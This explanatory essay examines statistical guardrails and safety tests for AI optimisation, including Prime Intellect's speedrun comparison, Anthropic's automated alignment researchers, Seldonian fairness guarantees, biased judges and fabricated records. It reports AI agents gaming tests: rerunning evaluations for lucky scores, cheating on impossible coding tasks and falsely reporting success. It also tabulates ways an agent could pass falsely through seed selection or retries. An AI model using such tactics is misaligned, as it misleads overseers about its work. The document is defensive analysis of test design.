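Prime Intellect tightened the procedure for a larger comparison in August 2026, because agents in earlier runs had exploited the choice of sample size to pass the test. The comparison, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models, each on eight GPUs without internet access. To claim a record, an agent starts a locked script that trains its recipe on eight fixed seeds and logs the source code and all eight losses. A second locked script accepts the claim if the mean loss is below 3.27859.

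The threshold is 3.28 − 0.004/√8, or about 3.2786. Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe would pass it by luck alone about once in a thousand tries. With the students' standard deviation of 0.0014, a recipe whose true mean is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 500 tries.

The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass the stricter threshold here. The 40 extra steps may reflect that threshold, different hardware or luck in the original entry. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, reduced the count to 2,726. Opus 5 reached 2,920, Kimi K3 reached 2,930, and the weakest models with a valid record stayed above 3,200.

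The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how they handled noise. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of methods after one run. If a change truly lowers the loss by 0.001, and an agent compares one run with the change to one without, the better recipe looks worse 31% of the time. This falls to 19% with three runs of each and 8% with eight. Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds, used eight only when their own estimate of the noise justified it, and went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had earlier given up on.

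The instructions slightly overstated the noise. The agent measured the noise independently in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated among those with the best results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed reveals smaller differences with the same amount of compute, as pairing does for test questions.

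An independent language model audited every run hourly and reported no cheating in hundreds of audits. The locked scripts had already removed the easiest ways to cheat, so this is only weak evidence of what the same agents would do with a looser test. The ranking of the models is also less certain than the individual records. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two attempts by the same model typically differed by 54 steps, so a gap of ten or twenty steps between models is little evidence that one is better.

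### Automated alignment researchers

The speedrun's limit covers a single number that every entrant knows. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with a broader guardrail, in which agents had to make models safer without damaging their general abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods for a small open model and received a score on three to five safety benchmarks. The best methods improved results on all ten problems, and the gains carried over to a safety benchmark that the agents never saw.

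Three benchmarks served as the guardrail.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Change under the ten selected methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 300 | Level or higher for eight |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 200 | Level or higher for seven; falls of up to 10.0 points |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 200 | Lower for all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five |

Chen and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals but set no limit on how much capability a method could lose. A method failed only if its whole interval on some benchmark lay below the untrained model's whole interval, which is the lenient "no evidence of harm" rule. The sample size therefore determined the tolerance, and a method was rejected only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

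For example, suppose the untrained model solves 60% of 200 items and the trained one truly solves 50%. Each interval extends about seven points either side of its estimate, so the measured drop must reach nearly 14 points before the intervals separate. The trained model passes about 77% of the time. With fewer test items, even larger losses would go undetected.

The falls on IFEval are hard to attribute to chance. None was significant alone, but if training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about 0.5% of the time, even allowing for problems that shared the same untrained model. In its summary, Anthropic nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues are more careful, writing that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

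A non-inferiority test with a tolerance of five points would have rejected at least the five methods with the largest falls. If the trained and untrained models disagree on 15% of items, the test needs only about 370 paired items to give a method that does no harm an 80% chance of passing. The smaller samples kept each check to a few minutes, which makes sense for screening hundreds of methods, but a larger test could then have checked the selected methods.

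In two longer experiments, each lasting a week, teams of twelve agents trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on ten safety measures at once. Submissions also had to pass an over-refusal gate, which used a scale from 1 (best) to 10 to rate how often the model refused harmless requests. A submission failed if the confidence interval for its rating lay entirely above a threshold based on the untrained model.

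| Submission | Safety score | Over-refusal, with 95% interval | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, selected | 21.61 | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.024 |
| 32B, highest score, rejected | 48.02 | 1.871 (1.719 to 2.028) | 1.024 |
| 72B, selected | 38.66 | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) | 1.005 |

Both selected models measured slightly worse than the threshold and passed because the lower end of the interval just reached it. The harm was probably small, since even the upper ends are within 0.05 of the threshold. But the result shows how close a search gets to the limit set by whatever rule is applied. On the 32B model, every submission that scored between the selected one and the highest-scoring one failed the over-refusal gate.

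The safety fine-tune also assumed this conflict. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, methods that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, when the gate required 58%. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such trade-off across the models they compared, but it did appear across hundreds of attempts to improve one model.

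The agents were not allowed to pick the best of several seeds or evaluations. A monitor that read their logs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these were reruns of the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the test was rational. Its reasoning was sound, since repeating a noisy test is worthwhile when only the best score counts and another try takes almost no effort. Only one such rerun reached the top three for its problem, and none became a selected method.

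### Routes to a false pass

Replacing an estimate with a bound changes where an optimizer stops, but it still stops at a limit. In the speedrun, the optimizer shortens training until the mean loss is just below 3.2785 instead of just below 3.28. Similarly, a shared *Leaderboard* for agents on the step-counting track requires a single run to finish below 3.275, and its three baseline recipes, which need between 3,500 and 5,625 steps, are all listed at 3.274.

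Stopping there is harmless if the test is valid, because the margin accounts for the noise. An agent that wants to go further without a better recipe needs a lucky measurement. The next table shows how easily it can get one when the recipe's true mean is exactly 3.28, the standard deviation is 0.0014 and the test requires p < 0.01.

| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Rule that prevents it |
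|---|---|---|
| Runs eight preset seeds once | 1% | |
| Checks after 8, 16, 24 and 32 runs, and stops if it passes | 2.7% | Fix the number of runs |
| Repeats the eight-run test on new seeds, up to 20 times | 18% | Limit the number of submissions |
| Runs 16 seeds and reports the best eight | about 40% | Fix the seeds and count every run |

Choosing seeds is by far the most effective way to cheat, and the submitted logs look normal. Retrying is slower but doesn't require dishonesty, because an agent that makes a trivial edit before each new test may regard every version as a new idea. The 10,428 runs of the May experiment would fill about 1,300 batches of eight. If every batch had tested a recipe exactly at the limit, about 13 would have passed at p < 0.01 by chance.

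An agent that picks its stopping point from a run's loss curve gains few extra chances of a favourable result, because a run whose loss is lower than usual by chance tends to stay lower along its whole curve. In the last phase of the May experiment, for example, the agents scheduled about 3,050 steps but counted only the steps until the loss crossed the target, near 2,920. An agent can remove the remaining risk of selecting a lucky result with fixed-sequence testing, from the latest step to the earliest. The risk returns if the agent draws new seeds for each stopping point.

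### Rules for a test that an agent takes

The organizer can choose the seeds and the number of runs, and prevent the agent from changing either. Prime Intellect's August procedure does this, but it uses the same eight seeds for every claim, so an agent that submits many variants could gradually select a recipe that suits those seeds. Drawing new seeds after the agent has frozen its recipe prevents this.

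The system that launches the runs, not the agent, should record every run, including crashes and runs the agent stopped early. METR notes that the speedrun's public history shows only the ideas that worked, so nobody can tell how many attempts it took to set a record. A complete log lets readers see when a result was chosen from several seeds. The log should also cover changes that supposedly can't affect the guardrail, since that assumption produced the four doubtful speedrun records.

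If an agent may submit at most ten claims with a total δ of 1%, each claim gets a δ of 0.1%. With eight runs, this raises the required slack from 0.0015 to 0.0024. With 16 runs, the required slack is only 0.0013, so doubling the runs more than offsets the stricter test. Failed claims must also count toward the ten, because otherwise the agent can retry without limit.

The *Leaderboard* page gives its condition for several runs as (3.28 − mean)/√n < 0.005. The inequality points the wrong way. Human readers would probably guess the intention, but an agent that followed it literally would accept a mean loss of 3.5 and reject one of 3.2. A locked script that the organizer has tested on known good and bad recipes would remove the need to interpret the rule.

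The strongest protection is to let the agent search as it likes, then have another party test one frozen recipe on new seeds, as in a Seldonian safety test. Chen and colleagues did this for safety. They used one benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the winner with an audit that had played no part in the choice. They held back no such test for capability and screened every method on the same 700 items. In the speedrun, a final test takes eight runs, less than a thousandth of the number the two agents used in May.

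## What a passed test does not show

The 1.6-point margin between the 90% threshold and the required 916 answers out of 1,000 allows only for chance variation in which requests are tested. The guarantee also assumes that future users resemble the sampled ones, that the grader counts answers correctly, that nobody has altered the records, and that the metric measures what the developer cares about. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the resulting error can be as large as the margin, and testing more requests does not reduce that error.

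### When the population changes

Suppose 10% of the harmless requests in the held-out set concern medicines, and the model answers 70% of those and 94% of the rest, for an overall rate of 91.6%. If the share of medical requests later doubles to 20%, the overall rate falls to 89.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. The rate drops below the 90% threshold once medical requests exceed one in six. Testing on a larger sample from the old population would only give a more precise estimate of the original 91.6%.

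Giguere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, present Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for this problem. The user names the attribute whose proportions will change and supplies the new proportions. Shifty then multiplies each held-out result by

new share of its group / old share of its group

and computes the confidence bound from the reweighted results. In the example, each medical request counts double and every other request counts 0.89 times, so the average estimates the future rate of 89.2% and the model will almost certainly fail. The weights also make the average noisier. The margin of a normal bound on 1,000 requests grows from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

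If the user can give only a range for the new proportions, Shifty searches that range for the worst bound and returns the classifier only if that bound passes. A developer who expects 5% to 25% of requests to be medical therefore needs a model that passes at 25%.

Both versions assume that only the proportions change. If medical requests become harder, the weights are wrong. The weights also can't account for a group missing from the held-out set. If a new kind of request makes up 2% of traffic and the model refuses all of it, a 91.6% answer rate falls to 89.8%.

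Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on records from the 1994 US census. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with limits on how differently the classifiers could treat black and white people, and then changed the proportions of men and women in the population. Ordinary Seldonian classifiers met the limits on the original population but often broke them after the change. Shifty's failure rate stayed below the 5% allowed by δ, though Shifty needed slightly more data to return a solution consistently.

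There were only 25 trials for each amount of data, and 25 trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 11%. The researchers also created the shifts by resampling, so the method's assumptions held exactly. The results are good evidence that the correction works when the user forecasts the change correctly, but real forecasts may be wrong. Failure rates can also make small misses look serious. RFLearn, an earlier method built for a related kind of shift, broke one of the limits in every trial, but by only 0.0175 on average.

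Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy. A newer comparison, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), discarded up to five of ten Shifty runs at some fairness limits because they returned no solution.

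### Gradual drift and changes caused by the model

A population can also drift without any change in known groups. Yan and colleagues adapt sample average approximation to this case. The user sets a limit on how far the distribution can move over a given time, measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. The method counts a recorded scenario as satisfied only if the decision meets the constraint for every scenario within a certain distance of it. The distance around a record can be larger for older records, since the distribution has had more time to move.

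This protection can require a large safety margin. Suppose a grid operator knows that the distribution of demand has moved by at most 2 MW on average. Demand could then have risen by 100 MW in 2% of hours and stayed the same in the rest. If the operator reserves two of the five percentage points in ε for drift, the balls need a radius of 100 MW, which is twice the standard deviation of demand in the earlier example. The operator also has to assume the limit on drift, because past data can't be used to determine how fast the distribution will change.

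A change is easier to handle when the new model causes it. Prinster and colleagues point out that a developer knows how likely each action is under both the old and new policies, even without knowing how the world will respond. Those probabilities supply the weights that Shifty has to get from a forecast, but they can't correct for changes in what users ask.

The simplest protection against all these changes is to repeat the test regularly on recent requests. Retesting requires no forecast, but it detects a problem only after users have experienced it, so the developer should keep an older model ready as a replacement.

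### Effects that take years to appear

Some harms appear long after the decision that caused them. A bank's classifier may treat two groups of loan applicants equally by every usual measure and still leave one of them poorer two years later. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, constrain the later outcome directly:

g = τ − expected outcome for the protected group,

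where the outcome might be the savings rate after two years and τ its average under the current classifier. Their algorithm, ELF, needs records of what the current classifier predicted and what happened to each person afterwards. It reweights these records in the same way as the 2015 policy-improvement algorithm reweighted its logs.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether a person would have a full-time job, and the outcome had to improve for both White and Black youth, with δ at 10% for each group. In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a classifier that violated either constraint. It returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, while methods without the guarantee exceeded 90%. Those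 methods always violated at least one constraint.

The later outcomes in this experiment were synthetic. In the main setting, the researchers calculated each person's outcome as 0.9 times the prediction plus a smaller random term. The constraint therefore in effect required the new classifier to predict employment for each group at least as often as the old one did. Methods designed for other definitions of fairness unsurprisingly failed it. The experiment supports the statistical method but provides no evidence about how such predictions affect young people.

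Using ELF also involves a trade-off in when to measure outcomes. An outcome measured after ten years may be closer to what matters than one measured after two, but the records are at least ten years old. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since then, and that this assumption becomes less reasonable as the delay grows.

### A biased grader

Suppose a language model grades the test and counts some refusals as answers, which overstates the answer rate by two points, more than the 1.6-point gap. A model that answers just under 90% of requests then appears to answer about 92%, so it passes 70% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 requests, it would pass practically every time, because a larger test measures the inflated rate more precisely.

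The developer can correct for the bias by having people label a random subset. For example, suppose the judge counts 9,400 answers in 10,000 requests, and reviewers check 1,000 of those requests. The judge has counted 25 refusals as answers and 5 answers as refusals, so it overstates the rate by about two points. The developer can then proceed as follows, using normal bounds and half of δ for each:

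1. The rate that the judge would report for all users is at least 93.5%.
2. The judge overstates the rate by at most 3.1 points.
3. The true rate is therefore at least 90.4%, and the model passes.

This calculation wastes much of the information. If the reviewers found 920 answers in their 1,000 requests, their labels alone would give the same 90.4%. A better method subtracts the estimated bias from the judge's rate and computes one bound on the result with all of δ, which gives 91.0%. The developer would need about 2,100 human labels to get an equally narrow margin without the judge.

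The reviewers have to check responses from the model under test, because a judge that was accurate on the old model's plain refusals may misread the new model's polite evasions. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so it does not remove any mistake the reviewers share with the judge.

The same problem affects learned cost models. The HC-RLHF guarantee of Chittepu and colleagues covers only the cost model's scores, and the final test left a margin of about 0.02 standard deviations. If those scores understate harm by 0.1 standard deviations, the error is five times the margin.

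Training makes such an error more likely. It pushes the language model towards responses that the cost model scores as harmless, including any that are actually harmful, and the final test then uses the same cost model. Testing on fresh prompts can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not to the cost model. A second cost model would help only if it made different mistakes, which is doubtful if it learned from the same comparisons. It would be safer to have people label a sample of the final responses as harmful or harmless and to apply the limit to the share they label harmful.

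### Altered records

A few bad records can defeat some safety tests. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas studied tests that evaluate a new policy using records of an old one. They added fabricated records to 1,500 genuine ones in a simple navigation task and in a simulation of diabetes treatment. With one common way of weighting the records, a single fabricated record made the test accept a policy worse than the current one. With another, it took 49, or about 3% of the data.

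These tests are fragile because they reweight the records, so one record can count as much as many others combined. Ozisik and Thomas assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows every detail of the test. Ordinary errors would seldom do as much damage per record, but they can come in batches. The researchers note that 49 records could be one morning's data from a misconfigured insulin pump.

Their defence, called Panacea, caps the weight of any one record. The user states how many records may be corrupt and how much distortion is tolerable, and the algorithm derives the cap from those numbers. At a strict setting in the diabetes simulation, defeating the test took 65 fabricated records instead of one. However, the experiments gave Panacea the exact number of fabricated records, which a real user would have to guess. A tight cap also discards genuine evidence, so the algorithm keeps the old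 policy more often.

A plain count is much harder to distort. If at most k of the 1,000 results are wrong, they can raise the count by at most k, so requiring a count of at least 916 + k preserves the original δ. Allowing for ten wrong results raises the requirement to 926 and lowers the chance of passing from 96% to 71% for a model whose true rate is 93%.

A few data points can decide a close comparison even when none are fabricated. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examined public leaderboards that rank models by pairwise votes. Removing as little as 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first, and leaderboards with human voters were about as sensitive as those with AI judges. The paper chose which votes to remove for their effect, so losing votes at random would matter far less. But optimized models tend to finish close to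 a guardrail limit, where a few results can also decide whether they pass.

### Harms outside the metric

Even a perfect measurement of the answer rate does not show whether the answers are useful. The fine-tuned model could keep its rate above 90% by replying vaguely to requests it would otherwise refuse, which would leave users worse off even though the bound was valid.

Searching over many candidates can widen the gap between a metric and what it stands for. The winner's-curse model of self-improvement loops applies here too, with s as the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e as that of the metric's error. If the developer picks the candidate with the best score, the share of its lead over the average candidate that comes from error is, on average,

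e² / (s² + e²).

When s and e are equal, half of the apparent improvement is error, and a wider search increases the amount of error. In a loop, a new sample of requests shows which gains were due to luck, but here the error comes from the metric itself, so it recurs in a new sample.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this problem to be severe in research on whether advanced AI systems are safe. Researchers can't let a possibly dangerous system act freely to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how much a good result on a substitute reveals about whether the system is safe. If AI agents do the research and learn from human approval, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.

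There is some evidence that agents exploit weak checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those failures were easy to recognize because no honest solution existed, but their argument concerns tasks where nobody has such a check. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, however, the safety gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. A developer can test whether gains carry over by holding back a different measure of the same behaviour and using it only at the end.

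### Whether a numeric guarantee creates false confidence

A statement such as "safe with 95% confidence" is easy to repeat without its conditions. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) raised this concern in its review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper and suggested telling casual readers about the limits of a mathematical guarantee. The published paper accordingly says that such guarantees are "not a replacement for domain-specific safety requirements" and that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

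Defenders of these methods reply that every safety decision rests on assumptions, and that a formal guarantee at least requires the designer to write them down. Giguere and colleagues list the conditions under which Shifty's guarantee fails, including a wrong forecast of the new proportions. A developer who reports only a 92% answer rate makes the same assumption about future users without stating it. Formal statements also let others check the reasoning. UMass' *AI Safety Research* describes a machine-checked proof of some safety components of Seldonian reinforcement learning. The proof rules out errors in that part of the mathematics but can't show that the assumptions hold in a given application.

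The reply is convincing about the method, but it doesn't prevent people from misreading the number. A more honest figure would include the chance that an assumption is false. The probability of accepting a bad model is at most

δ + the probability that an assumption fails.

If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the judge's bias exceeds the allowance, the total chance of error is up to 15% with δ at 5%. Lowering δ to 0.1% reduces the total only to 10.1%, and the test would need about 3,300 requests instead of 1,300 to keep a 92% model's chance of passing at 80%. That effort would be better spent on human labels. The 10% is a personal judgement, but leaving it out assumes there is no chance that the bias exceeds the allowance.

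### Many tests that share one error

Passing many tests may not make up for doubts about each one, because the tests can share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The risk looks very small if the papers are treated as independent. But if they all depend on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, the risk is much higher, even though no paper contains an error of its own.

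Suppose an unsafe model normally passes each test 5% of the time, but there is a 2% chance that the tests share a flaw, such as a blind spot in the judge, that lets it pass all of them. Adding more tests with the same flaw cannot reduce the model's chance of passing them all below 2%.

| Tests passed | Chance for an unsafe model, independent tests | Same chance with a 2% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
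| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 2.0% |

When the tests share a flaw, the second test helps considerably and later ones add almost nothing. Two tests with unrelated flaws, each with a 2% chance of being present, would reduce the risk to 0.5%, which is better than ten tests that share a flaw. A test with a different judge, source of requests or method therefore helps more than another test of the same kind.

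A model may be tested against ten guardrails, each at the full δ, even if all ten tests use the same requests and their sampling errors are therefore correlated. But one biased judge can make all ten bounds wrong in the same direction, and a self-improvement loop that keeps the same judge repeats the error in every round.

Shared errors are hard to find. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI systems doing research may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and whole groups of studies may share methods. Studies can also depend on each other as a group even when no two of them appear related. An agent could pick out a few key studies to make the evidence easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineering safety cases, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.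 They make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how strong these correlations are, so nobody yet knows how many independent tests a large collection of AI-generated safety research is equivalent to.
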